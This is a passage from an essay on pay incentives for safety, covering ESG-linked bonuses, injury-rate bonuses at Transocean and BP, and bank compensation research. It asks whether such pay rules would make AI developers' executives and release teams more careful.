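Pay linked to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals is the nearest common equivalent to a safety bonus. Shira Cohen and three colleagues studied listed companies in 21 countries and reported in 2023 that the share using such goals in executives' pay rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. After adopting them, companies tended to improve on measures such as emissions, but not in their financial results. In 2019, Flammer and two colleagues had reported similar gains at large US companies. But a company that had already decided to cut emissions might add a bonus for doing so, and researchers could then wrongly attribute the cut to the bonus.

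Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita are much more sceptical. In their 2022 paper, *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, they examined the pay plans of 100 of the largest US companies, slightly more than half of which used such goals. The goals covered only a few aspects of a few groups' welfare, and executives who pursue narrow goals may neglect everything else. In nearly all cases, outsiders couldn't tell whether the goals were demanding or just a way to pay executives more.

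Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett later found support for this suspicion. Only about 2% of the large companies they studied reported missing all their ESG targets, compared with 22% that missed all their financial ones. This gap suggests that companies set easier ESG targets, though they could also be much better at meeting social goals than financial ones.

Both sides could be right, since a company might cut its emissions to meet a bonus target and still overpay its chief executive for doing so. The safety of an AI model is harder to measure than emissions and closer to the vaguer goals that Bebchuk and Tallarita criticise, as Microsoft's security score showed.

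### Injury rates and the Deepwater Horizon

Factories and oil companies have paid people for safety for decades, usually by counting injuries. Staff may then stop reporting them. In 1999 Glenn Pransky and colleagues published a study of three industrial sites where managers aimed for no reported injuries. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported an injury or illness in the past year, although more than 85% had had symptoms caused by their work and 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties. Workers feared reprisals, and many thought pain was a normal part of the job.

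It is less clear how much of this is due to bonuses. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the research in 2012 and found only two studies of whether rewards for low injury rates reduced reporting. Neither found an effect, though several experts the office consulted believed there was one.

Safety bonuses can stay high after a disaster even if staff report every injury. In 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, safety made up a quarter of Transocean executives' cash bonus, and they received about two-thirds of the possible amount for safety. The formula took account of how severe incidents could have been as well as their rate, but the explosion was a single event, so it barely changed a rate based on a year of work across a large fleet.

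The directors could have overridden the formula. A year earlier they had withheld all the executives' bonuses after four deaths. The executives gave up about $250,000 in 2010 safety bonuses, which went to a fund for the victims' families.

BP had made a similar mistake before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that the company had treated its improving injury rate as a sign that the plant itself was safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a company can get better at preventing slips and falls while the risk of an explosion grows.

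### Would the findings hold at an AI developer?

The lesson from Transocean and BP applies most easily to AI developers, because it depends on what a company can count rather than on the motives of bankers or oil executives. An AI developer can count how often its chatbot gives bad advice or ignores a rule, and could pay executives for reducing that number. But it might learn very little from those counts about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

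Estimates of how much executive pay changes risk at banks don't apply well to AI developers. Researchers could estimate a bank's chance of default because thousands of companies had defaulted before, but there is no record of catastrophic AI accidents. Most of the bank studies also measure losses to shareholders or lenders. A pay plan could reduce those losses and still leave a developer willing to release a model that could harm people with no stake in the company.

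Founders are also far richer than the bankers in these studies. The median chief executive in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample had $35.6 million of shares and options, and Dario Amodei's shares were worth about 560 times as much when Anthropic listed. Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that very highly paid chief executives respond less to incentives in their contracts, so the results for debt-like pay and deferral are a poor guide to founders. The finding that large stakes did not make bank chief executives careful probably applies to founders too, since their stakes are even larger.

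The comparison is closer for hired executives, but Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no connection between a bank's performance and the incentives of its four best-paid executives below the chief executive. This counts against the idea that changing pay one level down would make releases safer. But those four may have had little say over the loans that went wrong, and the data did not cover traders or lending managers. A pay rule that covered the people who can approve a release might work better.

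#### Races and beliefs

The more cautious banks gave up some gains during the boom but lost less in the crisis. An AI developer that slows down may not benefit in the same way if its investors and engineers leave for a rival before anything goes wrong. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that some bank chiefs may have expanded their subprime business because they feared losing their jobs if growth slowed. A safety clause would not remove that fear. But pay jumped after Britain lifted the cap, which suggests that the cap had been restraining competition for staff. No single bank could have done that alone. For the same reason, AI developers would find it easier to accept strict pay terms that applied to all of them.

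Some AI founders believe that the technology is dangerous and that the world is safer if they build it before someone less careful does. The research on bankers can't test how pay affects people with that belief. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that executives who saw no danger would have behaved the same under any pay plan. A founder who sees the danger but thinks losing the race would be worse might also behave the same regardless of pay, and might even accept a large fine on their own shares to build the technology first.

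Boards at AI developers will likely respond to pay rules as other boards have. Banks raised salaries when the EU capped bonuses, and some deferred less pay when Britain lengthened the deferral period. Companies with clawback terms seldom used them. Boards at AI developers have the same freedom and more money, so outsiders should expect them to weaken any term that nobody checks.

Researchers could gather better evidence without waiting for a disaster. Sakalauskaite and Harris could compare colleagues at the same bank because the 2016 rule applied to only some of them. If a developer deferred pay for half of its release teams, with the pay cancelled if they skipped tests, and extended the policy to the rest a year later, an outside evaluator could count how often each group cut a test short.
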